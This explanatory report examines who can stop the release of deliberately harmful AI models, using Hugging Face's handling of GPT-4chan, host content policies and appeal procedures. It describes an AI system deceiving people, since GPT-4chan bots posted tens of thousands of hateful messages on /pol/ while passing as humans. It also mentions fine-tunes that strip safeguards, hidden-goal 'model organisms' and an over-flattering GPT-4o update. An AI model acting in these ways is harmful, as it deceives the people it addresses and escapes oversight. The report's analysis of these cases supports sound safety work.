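# Who decides whether a deliberately harmful AI model may be published and hosted

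## What counts as a deliberately harmful model, and who can stop its release

A deliberately harmful AI model is one whose maker intended the harmful behaviour or capability, whether for abuse, provocation or research. People publish these models the same way as harmless ones, by uploading the files to a host, which is a platform that stores other people's models and lets the public download or run them. The largest host is Hugging Face, founded in New York in 2016. Others are GitHub, Microsoft's general platform for software, and Civitai, which caters to people who make image generators. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) compared these hosts with industries whose technologies also have good and bad uses, such as drones and nuclear components. Most of those industries are moderately or heavily regulated, whereas anyone could open an account with a model host and upload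 a powerful model.

### Storing a model and running it

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and change the model, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Changing a model costs far less than making one. In fine-tuning, someone trains the model further on a smaller set of data until its behaviour changes. The result may be a complete new set of weights or an adapter (often a type called a LoRA), a small file that changes what the base model does without replacing its weights. An adapter does nothing without a base model, so a host that receives one has a small file whose effect depends on a much larger model, which may be harmless by itself and may be stored on another server.

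Hosts offer models in two ways. A host can store the model's file for download, in which case its involvement ends once the file is downloaded, and the model then runs on a computer the host cannot observe. A host can also run the model on its own machines, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, demonstration pages where visitors use a model in their browser. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, the default machine has two processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory at no hourly cost, and owners can rent faster hardware for up to $23.50 an hour. An owner can also make a Space "protected", which hides the source code from outsiders but keeps the app public.

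A model's files are useful only to people with some skill and suitable hardware, but anyone with a browser can use a model running in a Space. Whoever runs the Space can also log visitors' requests, which they couldn't do if people ran the model on their own computers. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) set up their own image-editing Spaces for *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, and logged 1,081 distinct requests from visitors in a week.

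### Four kinds of harmful model

- Models made to abuse people: Bouchaud and Semenzin found models on Hugging Face whose purpose is to "undress" the person in an ordinary photograph.
- Models made to provoke, or to imitate hateful speech: GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained in 2022 on posts from the message board 4chan, is the best-known case.
- Models made harmful for research, or "model organisms": an example is a chatbot that researchers train to pursue a hidden goal, so that colleagues can test whether their methods find it.
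- Scientific models tuned towards hazardous biology or chemistry: a team might, for instance, redirect a drug-design model towards toxic molecules.

These kinds of harmful model overlap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which researchers tailored open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to measure how much risk such tampering adds. The researchers' purpose is protective, but the weights would work just as well for someone who wanted to misuse them.

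Nobody can tell from a model's weights what its maker intended, so a host has to judge by something else. Gorwa and Veale set out three options: what the maker meant the model for, what people have actually done with it, or what they could or probably would do with it. They liken these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility without fault). Intended use is the easiest to judge, because the title and description usually reveal it. The other tests need staff who can foresee misuse, watch for it or weigh evidence of it. But intended use is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because a researcher who frankly describes a harmful model will look worse than an abuser who describes one blandly.

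The definition excludes general models that people misuse, but the border is blurred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. These models, which often have "uncensored" in the name, are popular. An uncensored image generator with 2.18 million downloads was among the trending entries on Hugging Face's *Models* page in autumn 2026. A host may struggle to distinguish a maker who removes refusals so that a model will discuss anything from one who tunes it to make nude images of classmates, even though their aims differ.

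Model files that carry malicious code are a separate problem. Some formats can hold instructions that run when a user loads the file, and an attacker can use them to take over that user's computer. Hugging Face offers malware scanning, but a model that writes racist abuse can consist entirely of ordinary numbers, with no malicious code for a scan to detect.

### From training to download

A doctoral student might fine-tune an open-weight chatbot to give reckless financial advice, in order to study whether the bad behavior spreads to other subjects. The student might also plan to post the weights alongside a paper.

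Before the student began, a company chose to release the base model, and it cannot see what the student now does with it. Its licence may forbid harmful uses, but a malicious user can ignore the licence. The company's main chance to prevent harm came earlier, when it chose the training data. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that leaving out whole scientific fields can build a fairly durable barrier, while filtering out toxic text does not. So the company may be able to do something about hazardous biology but rather little about hate speech.

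The student sees the most, including the data, the purpose and the test results, before anyone else needs to know that the model exists. The university, or the employer if this happens in a company, can forbid the release. It could see nearly as much as the student, since it often owns the computers, but it may not look. University ethics boards exist mainly to protect human subjects, and a project that trains a model on existing text may never come before one. A funder reads the proposal before the model exists and a report after the work ends. It can write release conditions into the grant if the proposal mentions a harmful model.

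Journal and conference reviewers get involved after the model is finished. They read the manuscript but seldom run the model, and they can reject the paper or ask for changes. They cannot block the upload of the weights, and machine learning authors commonly post both paper and weights before review is over.

When someone uploads a model, the host receives its files, name and description, and can see which account uploaded it. The host does not necessarily see the training data, so, as Gorwa and Veale point out, illegal material that the model has memorised may be discovered only after people are using it. Staff could run the model, but they would need to know which prompts to try.

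They would also need time. Hugging Face held over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, by Bouchaud and Semenzin's figures, and the Hugging Face counter has since passed 3.19 million. A Chinese news account of the company's summer report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, gives the number of models as 2.43 million in January and 2.96 million in July, a net gain of roughly 2,500 a day. Spending ten minutes on each new model would occupy about fifty reviewers working eight-hour days, which a large company could afford. A reviewer could read a model's description in that time but would need far longer to test for a hidden capability.

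Some smaller hosts have taken uploads in ways that give staff a chance to look at a model before it is published. When Gorwa and Veale surveyed the field in late 2023, Kaggle Models and Mage.Space took uploads through a form, and Modelplace.AI took them by email. At the other extreme was Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer system with no content policy and no known jurisdiction.

The host's suppliers, such as card processors and cloud providers, rarely see individual models. They know the host's line of business and any complaints and news stories that reach them. They can threaten to stop serving the host altogether, but an owner has finer control. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). The parties expect to complete the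 sale in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). After that, Nvidia will presumably have the final say over the host's rules.

Regulators and courts mostly act last. Lawmakers can act on a whole category of AI systems in advance. In June 2026, for example, the European Parliament approved a ban on systems designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent. The ban is planned to start on 2 December. But a regulator usually learns about a particular model from a complaint or the press. Gorwa and Veale note that EU market-surveillance law lets authorities order takedowns, although the EU's AI Act gives hosts no clear role. A court can compel the maker and the host to hand over evidence, so it may eventually know more than anyone except the maker.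 However, it may not get that evidence until years after the model became available to download.

Far fewer people can stop a release when the maker works alone. Someone who uploads an undressing model under a false name has no university, grant or reviewers, so the host is the first outsider who can object. The doctoral student has to get past several more people, even though the student's model is probably less dangerous.

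### Copies that nobody can recall

A host can delete its own copy of the weights but not the copies people have already downloaded, which is why the order of the decision points matters. Casper and colleagues give two OpenAI models as examples. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done the same for every user of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

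Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that users can share weights through peer-to-peer networks whatever the developer wants. Users can also alter the weights before sharing them. Tse and colleagues describe how this lets more people do harm. A skilled team removes a model's safeguards once and re-releases it, and ordinary users then download a version they could never have made.

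A takedown can still be useful. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, and that 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads. Taking down an obscure model in its first days may therefore leave very few copies behind. When a model is notorious, however, publicity brings downloads and complaints at about the same time. Closing a Space cuts off all its visitors at once, including those who could not have run the model themselves, unless somebody has already cloned it, which Hugging Face allows anyone to do with a public Space.

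### Marginal risk

Whether a release is worth stopping depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with existing tools. A language model that recites facts from an encyclopaedia adds almost no marginal risk, even if the facts are alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst gives evidence that open models increase the risk, estimates how easily new defences could address the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

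They also judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for NCII. They made these judgments in early 2024, and the first can't be assumed to hold for the far stronger models of 2026. The reasoning behind the second has held up better. People had long made fake nudes in Photoshop, but that took skill. Now someone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and share the result, which people with no expertise can then use. Kapoor and colleagues thought it hopeless to stop the spread of general image models, many of which run on a phone or laptop, but they argued that cracking down on the distribution of models tailored for NCII was feasible and warranted.

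Marginal risk alone does not settle a release decision, as they acknowledge. It leaves out the benefits, which are the only reason to publish a model organism, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. It also depends on what the model is compared with. A new undressing model adds a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, but almost none compared with ten similar models on the same host. A host that always compared the newest upload with what was already available would rarely find a reason to remove anything. Tse and colleagues see the same difficulty in successive releases of general models, where small increases in risk can compound into a large one even though each release looks acceptable on its own. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and consider whether to change the threshold for release.

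## How Hugging Face decided the case of GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, on about 3.5 years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Users of the board commonly post racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages. Academics had already collected and published the posts, so anyone could download both the model and the data. The collection held 134.5 million posts, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, Mellor's (2022) report for Fortune.

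Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 messages in a few days. In the video quoted in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), Kilcher said that nine bots wrote about 15,000 messages in one 24-hour stretch, more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. Blank posts eventually revealed the bots. The model had learned to imitate people who post only a picture, but the bots could not attach one.

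On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, released code for running the model on a server, and opened a website where people could try it. He did not release the code for the bots, which he called "engineering-wise the hard part" in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile with entirely predictable results* (2022). In the model card, the description that accompanies an upload, he warned that the model would very likely produce hate speech and advised against deploying it without strict limits. He also suggested uses for it, such as studying anonymous forums and detecting toxic text, as Boing Boing's *AI text generator trained on 4chan* (2022) noted.

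Hugging Face knew about the release in advance, which is rare for a host. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face tweeted that Kilcher had contacted the company before uploading the model, but that its feature for gated access was not ready and "we probably should have asked him to delay the release". Andrey Kurenkov quotes the tweet in his account of the affair for The Gradient (2022).

### Keep, gate, block

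On the day of the video, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, asked Hugging Face's Margaret Mitchell on Twitter whether she knew the site was hosting a model designed to produce harmful content. The argument then moved to the model's discussion page. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student in data science at the University of Vermont, posted there as KCramer. In a thread titled *Decision to Post*, she asked Kilcher why he had let the model write 30,000 unfiltered posts.

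Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, answered in the thread on 6 June. He called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said that the company had decided, after much internal debate, to keep the model. He required the model card and the video to warn clearly about the model, and the widget for trying it in the browser to stay off. Delangue thought that the field would learn from seeing what such a model could do, and that it might help researchers study the parts of the web that already end up in the training data of large models. He also cited the model's good score on a truthfulness test and said that a gate on access was coming.

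Several users objected that Hugging Face had turned off the demo but left the weights available to download, which they considered the greater risk. One pointed out that a visitor typing into the demo gets one reply at a time, whereas someone with the weights can generate and post text automatically, as Kilcher had just done with his bots. The same user suggested disabling the model until the access gate was ready, and others agreed, since people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

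On 7 June Delangue tweeted that a first version of the gate was live. Mellor reports that engineers in Paris had started on it as soon as they woke up. Delangue told Vice the same day that Hugging Face had blocked all downloads, so the gate had little time to take effect. By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, and a user in KCramer's thread said he had copied the files to other hosts.

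Later in June the company made the block indefinite. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan* reported that the company had looked for a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research, and had found none. No gate could ensure that once people had the weights. The model's page stayed up, and Hugging Face still listed it on Kilcher's profile in 2025.

Hugging Face had no content policy at the time and published its first only in August 2022. Gorwa and Veale found that its terms of service from 2021 let it remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. It could therefore have taken the model down on the first day, but it had no written criteria for deciding whether it should. Delangue and his staff had to work out their reasons in public while people kept downloading the model. They decided to keep it up on 6 June and blocked it on 7 June. Little new information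 about the model emerged in between, apart from the rising download count and the results of four prompts that Cramer had tried. It is hard to tell how much the publicity influenced the decision to block it.

### "An actual, concrete instance of harm"

Kilcher's main defence in the thread was to challenge Oakden-Rayner to give "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that came from public access to GPT-4chan and would not have been possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He treated the bots as a separate matter, since Hugging Face had only stored the files.

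Kilcher's argument is a very demanding form of the marginal-risk argument. It was reasonable to compare the model with tools that were already free, but only a few days after the release, he also wanted evidence of harm that had already happened. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that this was enough. Keyes compared the release to throwing gas station cards over a prison wall, which is foolish even before the first parolee starts a fire. The procedure that Kapoor and colleagues later proposed also doesn't require a victim, only evidence of increased risk.

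Other critics thought the harm might never appear as an identifiable incident. Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, compared exposure to such text to passive smoking, and Roman Ring of DeepMind thought the bots had reinforced the opinions of people on /pol/. They may well be right, but a host can hardly base a decision on harm that nobody could detect even in principle, because the same could be said of many models.

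Kurenkov's reply in The Gradient was more useful because he asked whose work the release would reduce. Kilcher had explained the method and supplied the trained weights and the code to run them, so a person who could program but had never trained a model could skip several steps. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. He argued that most websites require a login and that even 4chan had blocked him. He also told Vice that the model was hard to steer and "very unsuitable for running targeted anything".

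KCramer prompted GPT-4chan with four harmless tweets from her own feed, and three of the responses were offensive or conspiratorial. Nobody in her thread reported giving GPT-J the same prompts for comparison. GPT-J would presumably have produced such responses less often, but we can't tell how much less often from four prompts to one model.

On this evidence, Kilcher was probably right that an experienced machine learning engineer gained little from the release. But he held back the bot code and cited this in his defence, which suggests he saw a risk that finished parts would save other people work in misusing the model. Finished weights also save them work, though less. The ease of remaking the model also weakens the case for publishing it, because a researcher who needs a hate speech generator can fine-tune one too. Kurenkov lists four research projects that generated hate speech with language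 models to improve its detection, and none of them released a model trained to generate it.

Some of Kilcher's defenders made a broader argument. In a second thread on Hugging Face, which Kilcher had opened under the title "Conditions for availability", an anonymous user wrote that "a model is a tool". A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued more fully that sharing a model is telling people how to use some mathematics, and that whoever then does harm with it bears the whole responsibility. Even someone who accepts this view can think that Hugging Face should have refused to host the file, because the company was deciding what to store and distribute, and it can decline to supply a tool without blaming its maker.

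### The truthfulness score

The most surprising evidence of a benefit was the test score that Delangue had cited. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Language models tend to repeat misconceptions they have learned from human writing. The best model tested in the paper was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Kilcher found that GPT-4chan scored higher on this test than GPT-J and GPT-3, and announced in his video that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

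Kurenkov disputed this in The Gradient. In the multiple-choice version of the test, all three models did worse than chance because the wrong options are common misconceptions. A slightly better score may therefore mean only that fine-tuning had erased some of the misconceptions GPT-J had learned and made its answers more random. Kurenkov expected that fine-tuning it on random strings of characters would have raised the score even more.

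In the other version, models write their own answers, and an answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims. "No comment" counts as truthful, and so does a true remark about something else, so a model can gain points by going off topic, as 4chan posters often do. The grader was a language model too, and it was probably grading text unlike any it had been trained to grade.

A commenter in *[Linkpost & Discussion] AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, added that smaller versions of GPT-3 do better on the test than larger ones. That makes GPT-4chan's win over the much larger GPT-3 unsurprising, but it doesn't explain the win over GPT-J, which is the same size as GPT-4chan.

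A later remake, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, got the opposite result. Its developers trained a newer open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, on more than two million threads from the same collection of /pol/ posts, and the model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.33 to 48.54. They concluded that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire makes a model worse at picking out facts. Together, the two results rule out Kilcher's general claim. Kurenkov's explanation might cover both cases if noisy training text raises a very low score and lowers a better one, but two models are too few to tell.

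The result still had some value as a criticism of the test. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) counts it as a legitimate contribution to AI research, since a measure of truthfulness is questionable if a blatantly toxic model beats milder ones on it. Kilcher later said that this had been his point, although Kurenkov could not find anywhere that he had presented it that way. Kilcher told Vice that he posted the model so that others could reproduce his results. Other researchers needed the weights to do that, but the general public did not. He had already invited researchers to contact him for the logs of the bots' conversations, and he could have shared the weights in the same way.

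### Oakden-Rayner's proposal

Oakden-Rayner objected only to letting anyone download the model, not to training or testing it. The bots' posts were the evidence of risk. Kilcher had exposed a forum's users, many of them teenagers by Oakden-Rayner's account, to tens of thousands of hateful messages without their knowledge, which no research ethics board would have approved.

In KCramer's thread, Oakden-Rayner proposed that the host borrow the rules for sensitive medical data. To get such data, researchers commonly register, describe their project and sign an agreement on how they will use it. For MIMIC, a database of patient records, they must also pass a course in research ethics. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Oakden-Rayner calling Hugging Face the "model custodian" and asking it to set up an ethics review and require approval or usage agreements for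 access to harmful models.

This has the advantage of reaching people like Kilcher, who worked outside any institution and had no ethics board to answer to. It would also have met his wish for reproducible results. The analogy with medicine is imperfect, since restricting access to a medical database mainly protects the privacy of the patients in it, while restricting access to GPT-4chan would protect strangers from its output. Hugging Face would also have needed someone to read the applications, when it had only a small staff and, as Delangue admitted, was "just scratching the surface" of ethics review.

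Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan because no access restrictions could ensure that the model would be used only for research. Data-use agreements in medicine can't ensure this either, but they require users to identify themselves and face consequences for misuse, and custodians of medical data accept the remaining risk.

Hugging Face now hosts a model, Yotsuba, under terms close to the proposal, except that its makers, frzr-labs, do the vetting. They restrict the weights to "verifiably legitimate researchers", institutions and safety teams, case by case, and forbid users to post the model's output in public. They also link to a website for trying the model. Delangue first did the reverse with GPT-4chan, closing the demo but leaving the weights open. *GPT4chan Series Release*, by another developer, announced two models trained on 4chan boards other than /pol/.

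### What the academics condemned

On 21 June, two weeks after Hugging Face blocked the model, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Liang and Reich objected to the bots. They wrote that there could be a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but that Kilcher's "decision to deploy this bot does not meet any test of reasonableness". He had deceptively posted over 30,000 messages without identifying the model as a bot. They did not mention Hugging Face, the weights or the downloads, and they used the word "release" only when reporting that Kilcher described the affair as a prank. Vee describes their statement as censuring the release of the model, but the statement does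 not go that far. Many signatories may also have opposed publishing the model, but signing the statement does not show that they did.

Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted deployment but disliked the condemnation letter. He said in Analytics India Magazine that such a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Vee doubted that there was a single "AI community" whose norms Kilcher could have broken. A few hundred people with credentials were writing to thousands, perhaps millions, of enthusiasts who use free tools and have no obligation to them. Kilcher had already told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic. He told The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project.

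## What hosts prohibit and how a takedown proceeds

Hugging Face had no written criteria when it dealt with GPT-4chan, but it published a content policy two months later, in August 2022. GitHub and Civitai also publish rules. All three ban sexual material involving minors and have rules against models for making sexual images of real people without their consent. They differ in how they treat dangerous code, how much discretion they keep and how much of their procedure they make public.

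### Hugging Face's two kinds of unwelcome content

Under the August 2022 approach, Hugging Face considers a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The company adopted this approach because, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, models that learn to produce more kinds of content can also produce more kinds of harm. GPT-4chan's origin would have counted against it, and the warnings on its model card would have counted in its favour. Kilcher wanted to treat the bots as a separate matter, but they would have counted as a use of the model. The approach gives moderators facts to look for but doesn't specify how to weigh a bad origin against careful handling.

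The current policy divides unwelcome content into two groups. The first is "restricted" content, which Hugging Face defines as clear violations of its policy or the law and acts on immediately. According to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, this group includes sexual content involving minors, nonconsensual sexual content and the exposure of private information. Hate speech and harassment are also restricted. Another part of the list, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, covers content that tries to "transmit or generate malicious code", along with nuisances such as mining cryptocurrency on the company's machines. The word "generate" extends the restriction to a model that writes malware, even if its own files are clean.

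The second group is "moderated" content, which Hugging Face judges case by case. Its main consideration is consent. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* applies this both to what users see and to how a model represents people's identities. The company also reserves the right to moderate further types of content as machine learning changes. ConductAtlas points out that this clause sets no criteria, process or requirement to notify anyone.

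In addition to both groups, Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) kept the company's older power to remove anything that concerns it, so an uploader can lose a model even after obeying every listed rule. Some discretion is hard to avoid, since nobody drafting rules in 2021 would have thought of GPT-4chan. But the only way for a researcher to find out in advance whether an unusual model will be allowed is to ask, as Kilcher did.

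### What uploaders must do first

Since 2025 Hugging Face has also required people, before they upload a model, to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The wording closely follows the duties that Australia places on "model distribution platforms", as summarised in the *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about Australians using models from the site to make such material, including depictions of real children. Hugging Face must now enforce the duty when it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own checks.

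It is unclear who has to comply, because eSafety describes the duty as covering all account holders, whereas ConductAtlas indexes the clause under Australian users. It is also unclear when the clause took effect. The policy was still dated 10 April 2025 when ConductAtlas captured it in August 2026, so Hugging Face either added the clause without changing the date or had it in place before eSafety's announcement.

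The duty puts responsibility on the person who knows most about the model. A careful developer might filter the data or test the model before uploading it. Someone who sets out to make an abusive model will ignore the duty, which then mainly gives Hugging Face another ground for removal. The duty covers only two kinds of material, and uploaders have no comparable duty to reduce the risk that a model will undress adults or write racist abuse.

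### GitHub's different treatment of exploits and sexual deepfakes

GitHub had to deal with dangerous uploads long before it hosted many models. Security researchers use it to share exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The same exploit can help a company test its defences or help a criminal break in. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permitted such dual-use work because it had decided that its earlier wording could seem hostile to researchers.

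Under its current rule, *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub assumes that these projects have good intentions. It bans using its platform to directly support an unlawful attack, such as by delivering malware to victims or controlling hijacked computers. It restricts dual-use code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack is using the copy hosted on GitHub. It then usually requires people to log in to see the code, and removes it only as a last resort. GitHub later lifts the restriction where it can, and it does not try to purge every copy from the site.

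GitHub recommends that people who publish such projects label anything potentially harmful and give a contact address, so that anyone with a complaint can contact them first. It makes an exception for npm, its software package registry, which it regards as a place for installing and running code, not for research. It would make sense for model hosts to make a similar distinction. They could be more tolerant of weights that a researcher has to download and set up than of a demo that any visitor can use.

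GitHub does not assume good intentions when a project makes synthetic sexual imagery. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans any project built to make child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery or violent extremist propaganda with AI, and any project that promotes or hints at such a use, with no exception for research. GitHub doesn't explain why it treats these projects differently from exploits, but the difference is fairly easy to justify. Network defenders often need a working exploit to test whether they are vulnerable, but hardly anyone needs a public undressing tool to protect the people it targets. Researchers who build detectors for fake nudes may be an exception, though they could get samples or a model privately.

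Hugging Face's list, as worded, restricts models that write malware, but GitHub would probably accept such a model as dual-use research unless someone was using GitHub's copy in an attack.

### Civitai's simpler rule

Civitai removes any model or image based on a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) extended the ban to both celebrities and private individuals, even in innocent pictures. The ban covers fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. That year Civitai also banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site has committed to child-safety principles for generative AI.

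A moderator can apply Civitai's rule on real people by recognising the face or finding a name in the description, without working out what the uploader intended or whether the person agreed. The rule therefore also stops an actor from sharing a model of herself. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might let such models return.

### A complaint from report to appeal

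Suppose a student finds an adapter on Hugging Face that a classmate trained on her photographs to make an image model produce nudes of her. She can report it from a menu on the model's page by choosing a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else) and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, her report then opens a public discussion that the classmate and any other visitor can read, so she may draw attention to the model before anybody has removed it. A report about a rude comment goes to the moderation team instead.

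The public thread lets other users add evidence, as they did with GPT-4chan, and lets the developer of a flawed but well-meant model fix it without waiting for the company. Hugging Face says it wants users and developers to settle disputes together where they can. That is sensible when a model lacks a warning, but not when a classmate made the model to humiliate the person reporting it. An uploader can block another user from interacting with his repositories, and Hugging Face doesn't explain whether a blocked user can still report one.

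If the student owns the copyright in the photographs, she could instead email a copyright notice. The classmate could contest it with a counter-notification, and under the terms that ConductAtlas quotes, she would then have 14 US business days to take legal action. She would have to argue that the adapter infringes her copyright. That point of law is contested, and it has little to do with why she wants the adapter removed. However, this route has a fixed timetable, while the guidance on ordinary reports gives no deadline for a reply.

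A staff member then has to decide what the adapter is for. At Hugging Face, the relevant facts would be the photographs it came from, how the classmate described it and any images people had made with it. GitHub has published a more detailed list for its rule on synthetic media. Its staff may look at how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation, the sites it links to and the kind of help its maintainers give users. They may also consider any other fact that indicates "a likelihood of furthering" a banned use. Under that standard, the student would not have to show that anyone had already made a picture of her, and Kilcher's demand for a concrete instance of harm would fail.

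Neither host commits to running the model during a review. Staff may run it anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether they did in a particular case.

Hugging Face can ask the uploader to take action on the model, lower the model's ranking, disable or remove it, or suspend the account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* lists the ranking option as a separate provision. In the GPT-4chan case, the company also asked for warnings, kept the demo switched off and built a gate to restrict access. A warning does not change what the model can do, and a lower ranking will not stop someone who has the link. For an adapter made to produce nudes of a named student, only removal would be adequate, and Hugging Face's policy calls for immediate action because the material is restricted.

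Suspending the classmate's account would probably make it only slightly harder for him to upload the adapter again. Hugging Face asks new users for an email address, a username and a full name, and requires these details to be accurate, but he could presumably register again with another address. When an account closes, the company tries to delete the account's repositories within 90 days but leaves copies that other users have made, so the student may have to find and report those too.

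### Notice and appeal

A host may not tell people why it removed their model. Hugging Face's terms allow it to close an account "with or without notice", but GitHub promised in its *2022 Transparency Report* (2023) to tell users when it restricts their content, and why, "whenever possible".

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, requires a host that restricts content to give the uploader a statement of reasons. *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the statement must cover the type of restriction, where it applies, the facts behind it and the legal grounds. Users then have at least six months to complain to the host.

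GitHub describes its appeals more fully than Hugging Face does. Under GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* policy, a user who accepts that a project broke the rules can fix it and ask GitHub to restore it. A user who disputes the decision has six months to appeal and can argue that GitHub got the facts wrong, that the project broke no rule, or that a milder measure would have been enough. A human decides every appeal. If the reviewer also made the original decision and wants to uphold it, a colleague must review the case independently. GitHub also accepts appeals against decisions to leave something up, so victims can use the procedure as well as uploaders. GitHub promises a final answer but sets no deadline for giving it.

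At Hugging Face, a user who disagrees with a decision writes to the company's legal address. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute settlement body under the DSA. ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* (2026) reproduces the clause in which Hugging Face commits to taking part in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says they are independent of the platforms, cost users little or nothing and guarantee human review. But their decisions do not bind the platform. The 2024 edition of Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* covered disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, so someone disputing a decision about a model would have needed another body, one able to judge a set of weights.

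Outsiders can therefore see more of how a case begins than of how it ends. They can read the rules and, on Hugging Face, the complaint. GitHub publishes figures on appeals. Both sites keep most of what happens between the complaint and the decision private, including who decided, whether they tested the model and why they chose one measure over another. If Hugging Face removes a whole repository, the public discussion presumably disappears too. The thread about GPT-4chan may have survived only because the company blocked the downloads and left the page up.

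### Why a model card cannot settle the matter

All these procedures rely heavily on the uploader's description of the model. Gorwa and Veale explain that this is a weak basis for a decision because a model contains content, as a book or a video does, but is also a tool that people can use in ways its maker never described.

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Researchers test for this by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues with the original words. GPT-J, which Kilcher fine-tuned into GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data by this measure. Gorwa and Veale liken a model that readily reproduces such passages to a compressed file. It makes little sense to treat a file that everybody knows how to unpack differently from its contents, because people could otherwise exchange illegal material freely by training models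 on it.

But a model can also produce content that was never in its training data in that form. A voice model can imitate a person saying things they never said, and a text model can combine facts from many sources into a biography of a private individual. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction. A host could therefore find every file in the training data acceptable and still be hosting a model that exposes someone's private life.

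A model is even harder to review because it is a tool. A moderator can see all of a photograph, but trying twenty prompts shows only twenty of the outputs a model can produce. The damage may also come from volume, because a generator connected to automated accounts can keep making new abusive images, each aimed at a different person.

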